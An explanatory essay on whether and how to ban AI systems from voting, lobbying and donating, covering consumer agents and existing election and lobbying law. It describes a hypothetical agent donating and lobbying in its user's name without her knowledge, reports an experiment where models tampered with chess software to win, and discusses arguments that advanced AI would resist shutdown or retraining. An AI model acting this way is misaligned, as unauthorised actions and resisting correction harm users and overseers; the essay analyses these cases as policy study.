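# Banning Political Activity by AI Systems: What a Rule Would Cover and How It Could Be Enforced

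## What counts as political activity by an AI system?

A ban on political activity by AI systems is a proposed rule that would bar them from voting, lobbying and giving money to election campaigns, with few exceptions. An AI system is software that uses a trained model to produce text, decisions or actions. Some are AI agents, which take actions themselves over many steps, such as sending email, filling in forms and making payments. Most of the relevant law is American, because courts and regulators in the United States have argued for decades about who may spend money on elections and on what terms.

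Suppose a user in Ohio connects a personal AI agent to her email account and payment card. Over several weeks, the agent processes her messages about a rent increase. One evening it finds a candidate for the state legislature who promises to limit rents, and it donates $50 on the candidate's website under her name and address. It then emails her current representative from her account, signing her name, to support a pending housing bill. She finds out about both the next morning. It is not obvious whether she or the software donated to the campaign and wrote to her representative.

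### What consumer agents can do now

Products on sale in December 2026 can carry out nearly every step of this. Muse, the personal agent that Meta (2026) launched in the United States in September, works in a browser, fills in forms, reads email and, if the user allows it, sends email from their account. It can pay through Link, a Stripe service that creates single-use card numbers. OpenAI's competing agents, called Dots, each have their own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). They can also sign in to websites with a user's stored passwords (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). Individual users at first needed a $100-a-month plan to use Dots, but on December 2 OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

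At least one person has already made a political donation this way, with an older and clumsier product. *I Donated to Sherrod Brown via ChatGPT* (Hodges, August 2025) describes asking ChatGPT's agent to give $50 to Brown, a Democratic politician from Ohio. The agent searched for Brown's website, found the $50 button and went through the card payment on ActBlue, the Democrats' main online fundraising platform. It then reached a form that needed more details about the donor and handed control back. Hodges was wary of typing a real card number into the agent's browser window and used a temporary one that expired after a single charge.

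Mechanically, a donation is a purchase with some extra conditions. On the ActBlue page of Progressives Win, a Democratic fundraising group, donors affirm that the money is their own and that nobody else supplied it for the purpose, that they are using a personal card in their own name, and that they are at least eighteen, are not federal contractors, and are citizens or permanent residents. Whoever drafted these conditions assumed that the cardholder would be the one giving. None of them concerns who chose the candidate, so the Ohio user meets them all even though she did not know about the donation.

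As their makers describe them, Muse and Dots should not pay without asking. Muse checks with its user before it sends an email or buys anything, and a separate program on the same machine, the Sentinel, must approve whatever Muse sends to the internet. Dots pay through a feature that, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), requires a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. So the Ohio user would normally have seen two approval requests on her phone before the money or the letter went out.

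These checks are design choices, though, and the companies can change them, as OpenAI has announced it plans to do. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) quotes the company as expecting users to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" in time, within spending limits, categories or periods that they approve in advance. *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (Axios, 2026) reported in June that the two companies were building a similar system, in which users set caps and restrict merchants, and the agent can eventually pay without a manual checkout each time. The checks also may not work as intended. *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails* (Paul, 2026) reports that Meta released Muse despite internal concerns about how it handles its access.

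The other obstacle is the website the agent is trying to use. Steele noted that Amazon had moved to block Muse from shopping on its site and that United Airlines had announced limits on agents. A fundraising platform could also try to block or limit them.

### The basic terms

The $50 in the Ohio example is a *contribution*, which is money or anything else of value that someone gives to a candidate, a party or a political committee. If the agent had instead bought online ads urging Ohioans to elect the candidate, without consulting the campaign, the payment would have been an *independent expenditure*, which is spending that supports or opposes a candidate and is not coordinated with any campaign. American law limits contributions far more tightly than independent expenditures. A *super PAC* is a committee that makes only independent expenditures and may take unlimited sums from companies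 and individuals.

The letter to the representative is *lobbying* in the broad sense, which means communicating with officials, for oneself or for a client, to influence laws or government decisions. American registration laws deal mostly with people who lobby for pay, so they don't cover a constituent's own letter. The broad sense is more useful here because an AI agent can write ten thousand letters without being paid.

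*Voting* means casting a ballot that counts towards the result of an election or referendum. The example does not include voting because an agent that works through a browser can advise on a vote but usually cannot cast it, since most American voters mark a paper ballot.

*Legal personhood* is the legal capacity to hold rights and duties, such as owning property, making contracts and suing. Human beings have it, and companies acquire it when their founders register them, but AI systems do not have it. Muse can transfer $50 but cannot own it, so a donation "by" an AI system is harder to define than it first appears.

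### Tool, delegate, independent actor, company

People who argue about AI in politics often have different situations in mind, and a ban that suits one situation makes little sense for another.

Hodges used an AI system as a tool. He chose the candidate and the amount, and the software carried out the donation. A constituent who has a chatbot tidy up a letter to a senator before sending it is also using AI as a tool. In both cases the *principal*, meaning the person who decides on an act and on whose behalf it is done, is the human. A ban that covered such cases would restrict much of ordinary political life, since campaigns and citizens now do much of their writing with some help from AI. It would also achieve little that a rule against the underlying act, such as a fraudulent donation, would not already achieve.

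Delegated choice, in which a person hands an agent both a decision and the means to carry it out, is a harder case. Ortutay (2026) uses email to contrast chatbots with agents in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*. A chatbot helps draft the words, while an agent could in theory receive a colleague's message, work out what its user might want to reply and send the answer on its own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has compared using Dots to delegating work to an engineer or "a chief of staff" (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*).

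The comparison with human advisers supports letting people delegate their political donations to AI. Wealthy donors have advisers who choose which campaigns to support, and nobody doubts that the donation is the donor's. If they may rely on an adviser, it seems unfair to forbid a nurse with $100 to give from relying on software. But an adviser is a person whom investigators can question and prosecutors can charge, and who works for one donor or a few. A single model may be choosing for many people at once; OpenAI puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion. If even a small fraction of them let it pick their candidates, a slight political bias in the model would affect where a large sum of money goes.

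There is also no clear point at which an AI system stops being a tool and becomes a delegate. Keverenge described an OpenAI demonstration in which a Dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two meals with prices. The user picks one, and the Dot waits for approval before ordering. If the Dot suggested donations to two candidates instead, the user would still choose one and approve the payment, but the Dot would have raised the subject and selected the two candidates. A user could leave more of the decision to the agent by saying "split $100 among candidates who support this bill" or "give $100 to whoever you think I would like", or by approving a yearly budget for "causes" in January and not thinking about it again. A ban has to specify which of these donations count as the user's own act.

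An AI system acts on its own account when it uses resources that it controls and no human being has made or delegated the decision. Suppose an agent sells programming work online, keeps the proceeds in a cryptocurrency wallet to which it alone holds the keys, and spends some of them on advertisements against a candidate who wants to regulate AI. Those advertisements have no principal, unless the agent itself counts as one. Muse and Dots do not act on their own account, because they spend their users' money. The coding agents that Visa and OpenAI envisage would come a little closer, because they would buy their own computing power, but a person or a company would still pay for it. The test has to be control rather than ownership, since an AI system without legal personhood owns nothing. A bill in Argentina on companies run by AI agents could make that distinction less important.

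The Ohio donation may belong in this category, depending on what the user had authorized, which the bank statement will not show. If she had told the agent to support candidates it thought she would like, she had delegated the choice to it. If she had connected her card so the agent could buy groceries, and it gave to a campaign unprompted, then no human decided to donate her money.

Spending by AI companies to shape AI law is separate from political activity by AI systems, although the two often go by the same name. Action Network's *No AI money in politics* petition calls on politicians to refuse funds from Leading the Future, a super PAC that, according to the petition, executives from OpenAI, Palantir and venture capital set up. "AI money" there means money from people with a stake in the AI industry, and people decide where it goes. A ban on political activity by AI systems would not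 change whether such spending is legal, and a ban on company spending would not cover an AI agent that has its own wallet and no company behind it.

The proposal therefore mainly targets AI systems that act on their own account. It also has to settle how to treat delegated choices, partly because an agent's operator could otherwise describe almost any act as delegated. It does not address political spending by AI companies.

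### Speed limits and safe driving

Supporters of the ban want it to be a *bright-line rule*, one that depends on a few plain facts and leaves little to judgement. Lawyers contrast such rules with *standards*, which set an aim and leave what it requires to be decided later. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a bright-line rule, while "drive safely" is a standard. With a speed limit, drivers know beforehand what is legal, the police need only a radar gun, and a court can decide a case in minutes. But a fixed limit fits some situations badly. It prohibits driving at 70 on a dry, empty road at noon, though that endangers nobody, and allows driving at 60 in thick fog, which could kill someone.

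Montana tried the alternative from late 1995 until 1999. Its highways had no numerical daytime limit for cars, only a duty to drive at a speed that was reasonable for the conditions. In *State v. Stanko* (1998), the state's supreme court threw out the conviction of a man ticketed at 85 miles an hour. It held that the statute gave drivers no fair notice of what speed would break it. The legislature restored a numerical limit the following year. Many states have both a posted limit and a general duty to slow down when conditions are bad.

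For AI systems, the bright-line rule might be "no AI system may make a contribution", and the standard might forbid using AI systems to exert "undue influence" on an election. The bright-line rule would stop the Ohio donation even if the user was happy with it afterwards. It would also miss an agent that makes no contribution itself but persuades its user to make one. A court applying the standard could in principle get both cases right, but nobody would know what was allowed until it ruled. That uncertainty would itself harm political speech, because cautious people would keep quiet.

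Speed is also easier to regulate than political agency because a machine can measure it. To write a bright-line rule for AI agents, lawmakers would need a fact that is nearly as easy to check, such as whose card paid or whether a person approved the particular payment. Muse's log of its actions and ChatGPT Wallet's purchase records would both help to show that approval. Most people care about who really chose the candidate, but that is the hardest to establish from records. A rule based on the fingerprint scan would be about as easy to apply as a speed limit, but a user who approved forty donations in a row without reading them would fully comply with it.

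## Why bar AI systems from politics, and why not?

The purpose of a ban determines whether it should depend on who paid for the political activity, who carried it out or who chose the candidate. Supporters have at least five reasons for a ban, and these don't all support the same rule. They concern copying, the low cost of producing speech, weak penalties, entrenchment and hidden control.

### Copies and votes

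Democracies give each adult one vote, which works only if nobody can manufacture voters. Anyone with enough computer hardware can copy an AI system, and the copies will have much the same goals. So if AI systems could vote, whoever made the most copies would win elections. Brakel (2026) makes this argument in *Should AIs be people too?*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for controls on advanced AI. He compares AI systems with rivers and companies, which the law has given rights. A river is a single thing, and a company acts only as fast as the people who direct it, but an AI system could become millions of near-identical versions overnight.

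Suppose one million people vote in an election between two candidates, A and B, and 10,000 copies of one AI system also get one vote each. The copies make up just under 1% of the 1,010,000 voters. If they all back B, then B wins whenever A's lead among the humans is below 10,000 votes. For example, if the humans split 504,000 to 496,000 for A, the copies' votes make B the winner by 506,000 to 504,000. With 10,000 votes, the copies can swing only close elections. But if their operator keeps copying until there are 1,100,000 of them, which takes seven doublings, they make up 52% of the 2,100,000 voters, and B wins even if every human votes for A.

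The copies have much more influence because they think alike. Voting as a bloc, the 10,000 copies add 10,000 votes to one side's lead. If each copy tossed a coin instead, their votes would nearly cancel out, and one side would typically gain a lead of about 100 votes (the square root of 10,000).

Giving one vote to each system and none to its copies would require someone to decide what counts as one system. Two copies that have worked for different employers for a year have different memories and perhaps different aims, and a developer who wanted more votes could train a thousand slightly different models. Some supporters of AI rights also see a danger in copying. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) want the law to let advanced AI systems own property and make contracts, but they oppose a right to replicate because the systems could soon outnumber humans many times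 over.

The argument is weaker for money, because copying a system does not copy its bank balance. Copying would still defeat limits on contributions, since these apply to each donor. If the limit were $1,000, a single system with $1 million could give a candidate only $1,000, while 10,000 copies sharing the same $1 million could give all of it, at $100 each. Copying would make no difference to independent expenditures, which have no cap.

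### Cheap speech and weak penalties

Writing to a legislator takes a person time, which limits how many letters arrive and lets officials judge roughly how much each writer cares. At twenty minutes a letter, one person would need 83 forty-hour weeks to write ten thousand. An AI system can write a letter for almost nothing, so AI systems with a right to political speech could drown out everyone else. Brakel also expects that AI systems with the right to speak and to sue would go to court against modest safeguards, such as a duty to label AI-generated content.

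But the time and skill that writing takes have always kept some people out of politics, including those who work long shifts or write English badly, and a chatbot helps them. AI systems also don't need rights to produce a flood of letters. A lobbying firm could order ten thousand from an agent, and a ban on AI systems acting on their own account would not stop any of them, because the agent would be acting for the firm. If the harm comes from the number of letters, it would make more sense to limit that number or to check that a real constituent sent each one.

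The argument about penalties comes mainly from Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens*. The law restrains companies largely by threatening the people who run them. Human chief executives fear bankruptcy, but they fear ten years in prison more. Prison is no threat to an AI system, and for one that runs a company, bankruptcy is the closest thing to death. Harari (2026), in *Se l’intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende*, the Italian version of an article for the *Financial Times*, concludes that such a system might do anything to avoid bankruptcy. His evidence is an experiment by Palisade Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, in which models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek played chess against a powerful program. When they were losing, they often tampered with the game's software to change the result. Harari's argument depends on whether the threat of a penalty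 would have stopped them, but the experiment tested only whether they would cheat to win. Brakel, more cautiously, says that nobody yet knows whether taking money from an AI system works like fining a person.

One reply is that legal status could make AI systems more accountable, a point Ezra Klein made to Harari in the *New York Times* interview *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion* (2026). The law treats companies as persons partly so that there is somebody to sue, and it could penalize AI systems or shut them down in the same way. Salib and Goldstein add that penalties might work if AI systems owned property they could lose, since a system that already expects its owner to switch it off or retrain it has little to fear from further punishment. Brakel warns, however, that a firm could set up an AI entity with few assets, have it take risks the firm doesn't want to take itself,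 and let it fail.

If penalties don't deter software, a ban on donations by AI systems won't deter it either. The ban would have to threaten people with penalties, such as the developer, the deployer or the campaign treasurer who accepts the money. If an agent has its own wallet and no human in charge, the treasurer may be the only person regulators can penalize.

### Entrenchment and hidden control

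Harari's other argument describes a loop. Legislators decide which rights AI systems have, and they need money for their campaigns. If AI systems can own money and donate it, they can pay for the campaigns of legislators who will give them more rights, including rights that help them to earn and donate more. A small first grant could then grow into something that voters never wanted and could not easily take back. In the interview with Klein, Harari gave this exchange of donations for rights as an example of what AI systems could do once the law recognized them as persons. His organization, Sapienship, issued a statement with him that likewise expects AI agents to "donate to political actors", according to HITRECORD's *Should AI Have Legal Personhood?*

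The *Financial Times* article applied the worry to a proposal by Javier Milei, the president of Argentina, who in June 2026 announced a new legal category for companies that could operate without human shareholders. Harari wrote that AI agents could make all of such a company's decisions, including decisions to donate to campaigns. The longer extracts in La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa* include the word "presumably" before his list of the company's powers, so the power to donate appears to be Harari's inference from legal personhood rather than something Milei promised. Milei thanked him and said he was preparing a reply.

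A fair objection is that companies, unions and pensioners all press for laws that suit them, and democracies cope. The loop also requires AI systems that seek more rights, and most systems today pursue whatever task their users set, but those tasks could lead some systems to seek rights. A trading agent told to maximize profit could find that a bank account in its own name would help, and support candidates who favoured allowing this, without being conscious or resenting its position. Harari also claimed that AI companies are pushing "very, very hard" for AI personhood to escape liability, though he gave no example of a company lobbying for it.

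The argument is most convincing as a case for acting early, because a legislature can grant rights to AI systems later but would struggle to withdraw them from systems that fund its members' campaigns. This supports an early ban on contributions, which would prevent AI systems from using donations to win more rights even if they were allowed to own property. Harari wants to go further and deny AI systems legal personhood altogether.

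The argument from hidden control also applies to ordinary consumer agents. A developer's training choices affect which candidates a model favours, and users can't see this influence. If they let an agent choose where to donate, their money may go to support the developer's politics.

Klein and Harari discussed some evidence that it would be hard to give a model a political bias on purpose. Klein recalled that Elon Musk had apparently told his company xAI to make its chatbot less "woke", after which it started talking about "white genocide" everywhere. Harari thought that a rich government could train a model to mislead people on a few subjects if it made that a priority, but that trying this on many subjects would ruin the model. This makes a broad partisan bias less likely. A narrow bias is still a concern, because a developer may care about only one bill, such as a bill on who pays for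 harm done by AI. The xAI case also came to light because it was so clumsy. A bias can also arise unintentionally. Klein noted that different companies' models learn from similar data and tend towards similar answers, so millions of agents could lean the same way.

A ban on AI systems acting on their own behalf would not address hidden control, because the users in these cases have delegated the choice to the system. Lawmakers would also have to restrict delegated choices, or require developers to test how their models choose between candidates and publish the results.

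### Who might a ban wrong?

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a mind that a ban would treat unjustly. In their story, set in 2080, a company called OpenMind uses brain scans of thousands of volunteers to build Emma, an emulation of a human brain. She is conscious and thinks at least as well as a normal adult. OpenMind tests and retrains her for the equivalent of millions of years of human thought, then sells access to her copies. Bradley and Saad list ten ways this plausibly wrongs her, and the tenth is disenfranchisement. Rational agents with capacities like hers have a strong interest in having a say over the arrangements that affect them. Laws and markets affect Emma, but she cannot vote, own property or make contracts. OpenMind also doesn't let her form political opinions, because they might annoy its customers.

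One answer to the argument for giving Emma a political voice is that she is very unlike today's AI systems. Bradley and Saad stipulate that she is conscious, and her human interests come from the human brains on which OpenMind modelled her. Nothing comparable is known about Muse or Dots. Bradley and Saad hold that any system with a non-negligible chance of having moral interests deserves moral consideration, but their case for Emma requires much more, because it relies on how closely she resembles a human adult. A weaker answer is that most countries deny the vote to children and foreign residents, who also have human interests. Children grow up, and foreigners can often become citizens or vote in their home country, but Emma has no such prospect.

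If someone did build Emma, the copying problem would become much harder. OpenMind makes many copies of her. If each copy has a fair claim to a vote, granting those votes could soon let the copies outvote humans, but refusing them would wrong every copy. Emma's vote might not be her own, either, because OpenMind deletes her belief that humans should not dominate AI systems when she starts to form it. Giving her the vote while that continued would mostly give votes to OpenMind. Bradley and Saad conclude that companies should delay building such minds until they can treat them ethically. The case gives legislatures a reason to include a review date in any ban.

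A ban could also deprive people of something useful. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent as a political delegate. Lavi argues that direct democracy fails in large countries because nobody has time to read and vote on every bill. An agent that knew its owner's opinions and values could do both. The owner would decide how much freedom to give it and could step in on any question. A strict rule that no AI system may vote would make this illegal.

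Copying does not threaten Lavi's scheme, because each citizen has exactly one delegate however many copies of the software exist. Hidden control does threaten it, since a few companies might supply the models behind all the delegates. Lavi makes her proposal conditional on engineers first solving problems of bias, error and safety. She then raises three worries that would remain:

- **Populism.** The delegates would get their information mostly from digital media, so anyone who could manipulate those media could shift a great many votes quickly. She suggests separate procedures for changing basic principles, as constitutions have now.
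- **Privacy.** A system that votes as its owner would vote has to hold a record of the owner's politics. Lavi replies that armies and banks manage to protect their secrets, and that people care less about political privacy than they used to. This seems too quick. The secret ballot also protects people from employers and relatives who want to know how they voted, and it makes votes hard to buy because the seller can't prove delivery.
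- **Power.** Leaders would have to build the system and then give up their own power to it. Lavi finds this the most pressing worry and allows that it may make her idea "paradoxical".

Her proposal is far from practical. In a milder version, the agent would study each bill and recommend a vote, and the citizen would cast it. This would keep much of the benefit and be legal under a ban on AI voting.

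Some critics think it is too early to settle the matter in law. A specialist in legal identity, writing in *Yuval Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood*, was surprised at how quickly non-lawyers had formed firm views on an obscure legal problem, and asked what Harari would put in place of personhood. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, regard AI agents' threat to the coherence of the law as a major and neglected risk. Legislators in several American states have nonetheless moved to deny AI systems personhood. The objection applies more strongly to these laws, which declare what an AI system is, than to a ban on donations, which only restricts what it may do. A legislature can forbid AI contributions for ten years without taking a view on machine consciousness. HITRECORD's statement likewise leaves open whether a machine could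 ever deserve personhood, while opposing granting it for the foreseeable future.

Another worry is that sitting legislators would write the ban, and they already have staff, donors and familiar names. A challenger with two volunteers gains more from software that drafts leaflets, answers voters' questions and finds likely donors. A broad ban on the political use of AI would therefore tend to protect incumbents. A ban that covered only acts without a human principal would still let the challenger use this software.

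### Property without politics

If the worst dangers come from political power, perhaps AI systems could have economic rights and no others. Salib and Goldstein make the fullest case for economic rights. They consider future systems that match or exceed humans at most valuable work and have goals of their own. They argue that under current law, such a system and its owners would each have reason to strike first, because the owners would want to switch it off or retrain it and it would want to prevent them.

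Suppose, using invented numbers, that two sides each score 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent scores 4 and leaves the other with 0. Attacking scores higher whatever the other side does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both attack and each ends up with 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that trade adds 2 to each side's score while peace lasts. Mutual peace then scores 5 and a surprise attack still scores 4, so a side that expects peace does best to keep it. A side that expects an attack would still do better to fight, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

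Trade on this scale needs enforceable contracts, which is why Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage. People might, for instance, supply computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. A single treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other would not work, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue. The argument also depends on humans continuing to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think they might, even to systems that are better at everything, as long as those systems have more valuable uses for their scarce computer chips. They accept that the argument would fail if the scarce resource were energy, which humans also need.

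Salib and Goldstein are undecided on whether AI systems should vote, enjoy free speech and assembly, or make campaign contributions, and say their framework makes "no strong prediction". If politics is mostly a way of dividing up public money, anything AI systems gained from political rights would be an equal loss to humans, and the rights would do little for peace. But a later government might tax away the property of AI systems that lack political rights. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and immigrants, who lack some or all political rights, live with that risk. American courts still enforce their contracts, and governments rarely tax them to ruin because trade with them is worth too much.

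The comparison is imperfect because foreign companies and immigrants have more political protection than an AI system would have with economic rights alone. A foreign company usually has a home government that will complain on its behalf, and many immigrants can become citizens. Permanent residents in the United States may already donate to campaigns, as the conditions on the ActBlue page show.

A ban would probably not keep AI systems' wealth out of politics, either. An AI system with $10 million and a legal bar on making contributions could still hire a lobbying firm, fund a research institute, buy a local newspaper or offer to build a data centre in a committee chair's district. It could also pay a *straw donor*, a person who donates someone else's money as if it were their own. A ban could keep AI systems off the electoral roll fairly reliably, since an official checks the roll and money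 doesn't buy a place on it. Contributions are harder to police, although they leave records. Hiring and investing are ordinary business, and a rule that stopped an AI system from doing either would take away most of the economic rights it was supposed to have.

Harari argues that legal personhood gives access to the financial, economic and political systems together. Brakel thinks the law can separate them. He distinguishes a "thin" personhood, which covers property, contracts and lawsuits, from the "thick" kind that citizens have, and says that companies have the thin kind, which does not include the vote or free speech. Brakel is wrong about free speech in the United States, where companies have speech rights and may fund super PACs. American companies first had economic rights and gained political ones later, so their history supports Harari's view.

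### What American voters think

Supporters of a ban can point to public opinion. Noble Predictive Insights polled 2,585 registered voters for The Center Square, a news service, on June 1–4, 2026. The sample included 1,013 Democrats, 915 Republicans and 297 independents who leaned to neither party, according to Columbia Gorge News (2026). The Center Square's *Voters Split on Whether There's Enough AI Regulation, New Poll Finds* reports that 77% wanted the law always to treat AI as "a tool controlled by humans" and not as a holder of rights. Brakel reports that 11% said advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, which leaves 12% who chose neither. On regulation of AI, 45% thought there was too little and 13% too much.

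A gap of 66 points is far too large to be sampling error, which would be about two points for a random sample of this size. But the "tool" answer combines two ideas, that humans should control AI and that AI should have no rights, and a voter might agree with only one of them. It also contains the word "always", so anyone who would deny rights to today's chatbots but keep an open mind about something like Emma had no good option. Neither answer mentions voting, lobbying or donations, and someone who regards AI as a tool could reasonably want to use it to give $50 to a candidate.

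## What does the law already forbid an AI system to do?

Legislators wrote American election and lobbying laws to apply to people and organizations, without software in mind. An AI system therefore has no right to vote, donate or lobby, but most of the prohibitions don't apply to it either. They apply to whoever uses it. Holding the user responsible works well for voting, less well for donations and badly for lobbying.

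### Voting

Every American state requires voters in federal elections to be citizens and at least eighteen years old. Under the Fourteenth Amendment, citizens are people born or naturalized in the United States, which rules out software. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 also requires people registering to vote to give a driving licence number or the last four digits of a Social Security number, if they have one, and officials compare it with government records. An operator who wanted votes for 10,000 copies of an AI system would have to invent 10,000 people, and anyone who knowingly gives a false name or address to register for a federal election faces up to five years in prison.

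Legal personhood would not let an AI system vote, since companies are legal persons and still cannot vote in state or national elections. There have been local exceptions. Newark, Delaware, let companies that owned property there vote in city referendums, and in 2018 one property manager cast 31 votes on behalf of different companies. The city later ended the practice.

The law is less clear about how much help a voter may take from software. Section 208 of the Voting Rights Act, added in 1982, covers voters who need help because they are blind or disabled or cannot read or write. They may choose any person to help them except their employer, an officer of their union, or an agent of either. A chatbot is not a person, so Section 208 gives nobody the right to bring one into the booth. It doesn't forbid bringing one either, so whether a voter may do so depends on state rules. Texas, for example,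 bans the use of phones within 100 feet of a voting station. Some states also require helpers to sign a form or take an oath, which software cannot do.

Simpler software already helps people vote. Under the Help America Vote Act, every polling place in a federal election must have at least one machine that blind voters can use in private. The machine typically reads the ballot aloud through headphones and records the choices the voter enters on a keypad, and it does not recommend candidates.

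There is much less control at home. Roughly three in ten American voters used a mail ballot in 2024, and no official watches them fill it in. California and some other states let disabled voters mark a ballot on their own computer, print it and mail it. An agent that works in a browser could presumably mark that ballot too. If the voter then signs the envelope, the vote is hers, even if the agent chose every candidate. Officials check her identity but not how she made her choices. People have always been free to copy a newspaper's endorsements or vote as a spouse suggests.

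Britain goes further and lets a voter who will be away on polling day appoint a proxy to vote in their place. But the proxy must also be eligible to vote, and under the Elections Act 2022 one person can act for at most four voters. Either limit would stop an AI system from voting for a million people, and both are easy to check.

The risk is greater in Estonia, where just over half of the votes in the 2023 parliamentary election were cast online. A voter identifies herself with an identity card and one PIN, then signs the vote with a second PIN. An agent with access to the card and both PINs could cast the vote, and the electronic record would look the same as if she had cast it herself. Voters can replace an online vote by voting again, online or on paper, which protects someone whose agent voted against her wishes if she finds out in time.

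### Donating

Federal campaign law regulates what "persons" do with their money. The definition of *Person* in the Code of Federal Regulations covers individuals, partnerships, committees, associations, companies, unions and any other "organization, or group of persons". It excludes the federal government and does not mention AI. The 2009 edition used the same wording. The Federal Election Campaign Act defines a contribution as something of value that a person gives to influence a federal election. An AI agent that pays with its user's card is not a person, so any contribution would be the user's.

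General legal principles lead to the same result. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (American Law Institute, 2006), a summary of case law that American judges often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, the user is in the same legal position as with any other faulty tool. An "AI agent" is therefore not an agent in the legal sense, as an estate agent or a broker is. Nearly every state has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a program can commit its user to a contract even if no human reviewed what it did.

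Suppose an agent, without its user's knowledge, gives $5,000 of her money to a candidate for Congress before a primary. An individual could give a candidate at most $3,500 per election in 2026, so the user has given $1,500 too much. The campaign has sixty days to refund the excess or, with her agreement, count it towards the general election. The user might have to pay a civil fine. A criminal charge is unlikely, because prosecutors would have to show that she broke the law knowingly and willfully.

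The Ohio user's $50 is a harder case. Her candidate was running for the state legislature, so Ohio campaign law would apply, but the same problem would arise in a race for Congress. If she had connected her card to buy groceries and didn't know about the gift, it is hard to see how she gave it "for the purpose of" influencing an election. Under the statute, the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the federal rules, could treat the payment either as her contribution, because it came from her card, or as an error for the campaign to refund.

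The law has a larger gap when an AI system spends from its own wallet. If no person made the gift, it is arguably not a contribution, so the limits would not apply. An honest campaign would still find the money hard to accept, because its treasurer must record the name and address of anyone who gives more than $50 and investigate gifts that seem illegal. In 2014 the FEC let a political committee accept up to $100 in bitcoin from each donor, on the understanding that donors would state their names, addresses and employers and confirm that they owned the bitcoin. An AI system could not truthfully complete such a form, and a human who let it use their name would break the ban on straw donors.

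No treasurer screens advertisements the way one screens contributions. The statute defines an expenditure, like a contribution, as something that a person makes, so an AI system that bought $50,000 of advertisements from its own wallet would have no duty to report them. Regulators would no doubt look for a human operator and treat the money as the operator's, but if they could not find one, they would have nobody to fine.

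Canada's rule on donations is simpler. Only citizens and permanent residents may give to federal parties and candidates, so companies and unions may not. In 2026 each person could give a party up to 1,775 Canadian dollars. A party that received money from an AI system, or from a company run by AI agents, would have to return it or hand it to the election authorities. But if the Ohio user lived in Ontario, her agent's $50 would count as her own donation, because who chose the candidate does not matter under Canadian law either. Canadian companies can still pay for election advertising, within spending limits.

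### Lobbying

Federal lobbying registration depends largely on how human beings spend their working time. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, only an individual can be a lobbyist. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbyist*, that individual must also work for a client for pay, make more than one lobbying contact, and spend at least 20% of their work for that client on lobbying during any three-month period. An email can be a contact, according to the House's *Lobbying Activities*, and a lobbying firm needs at least one individual who meets the definition. A firm that sold letters to Congress written and sent entirely by AI agents would have no lobbyists and so would not be a lobbying firm.

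Its customers might also fall outside the *Lobbying Disclosure Act*. The text published by the U.S. Senate defines a client as someone who employs or retains "another person" to lobby, and a trade association that subscribes to an AI agent for $100 a month has not retained a person.

Using AI systems can also take human lobbyists off the register. Suppose an association has one employee who spends 15 hours of a 40-hour week writing to congressional staff and preparing to meet them. That is 37.5% of her time, so she is a lobbyist, and *Registration of lobbyists*, in the U.S. Code, gives the association 45 days to register on her behalf. If an AI agent takes over the writing and she spends four hours a week supervising it, her share falls to 10%. The association then has no lobbyist and can drop off the register, even if it sends Congress ten times as many letters. Organizations that lobby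 through their own staff are also exempt if they spend no more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, and software makes it easier to stay within that limit.

If the association has a second employee who still qualifies as a lobbyist, it must stay registered, and its reported spending should presumably include the cost of the agent. Knowingly failing to comply can bring a civil fine of up to $200,000. The Act therefore works tolerably when organizations use AI alongside conventional lobbyists but fails when AI replaces them. Congress could fix much of this problem by counting contacts or money instead of hours, without mentioning AI rights.

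The European Union's Transparency Register comes closer to that. Under a 2021 agreement between the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, it covers any natural or legal person, and any formal or informal group, that tries to influence EU policy or legislation, however little working time they spend on it. If the trade association were lobbying in Brussels, its letters would count as its own activity even if an AI system wrote them. Enforcement is weak, however. Lobbyists need to register for certain privileges, such as meeting a commissioner, but an agent that only sends email doesn't need a meeting. The usual penalty for misconduct is removal from the register. An AI system acting on its own account would also be hard to fit into the EU's categories, since it is neither a natural nor a legal person.

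California has gone further by regulating the act itself. On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law requiring public comments at local government meetings to come from real people, not AI bots, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Someone who reads out a comment drafted by a chatbot is still a real person, so the likely targets are bots that submit comments themselves. Of the American rules described here, this is the closest to a ban on political activity by AI systems, but it covers only local government meetings.

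### Laws against AI personhood

State legislators have mostly taken another approach. According to the post *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills since 2022 that deny AI systems legal personhood, declare that they are not conscious, or do something similar. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted such laws.

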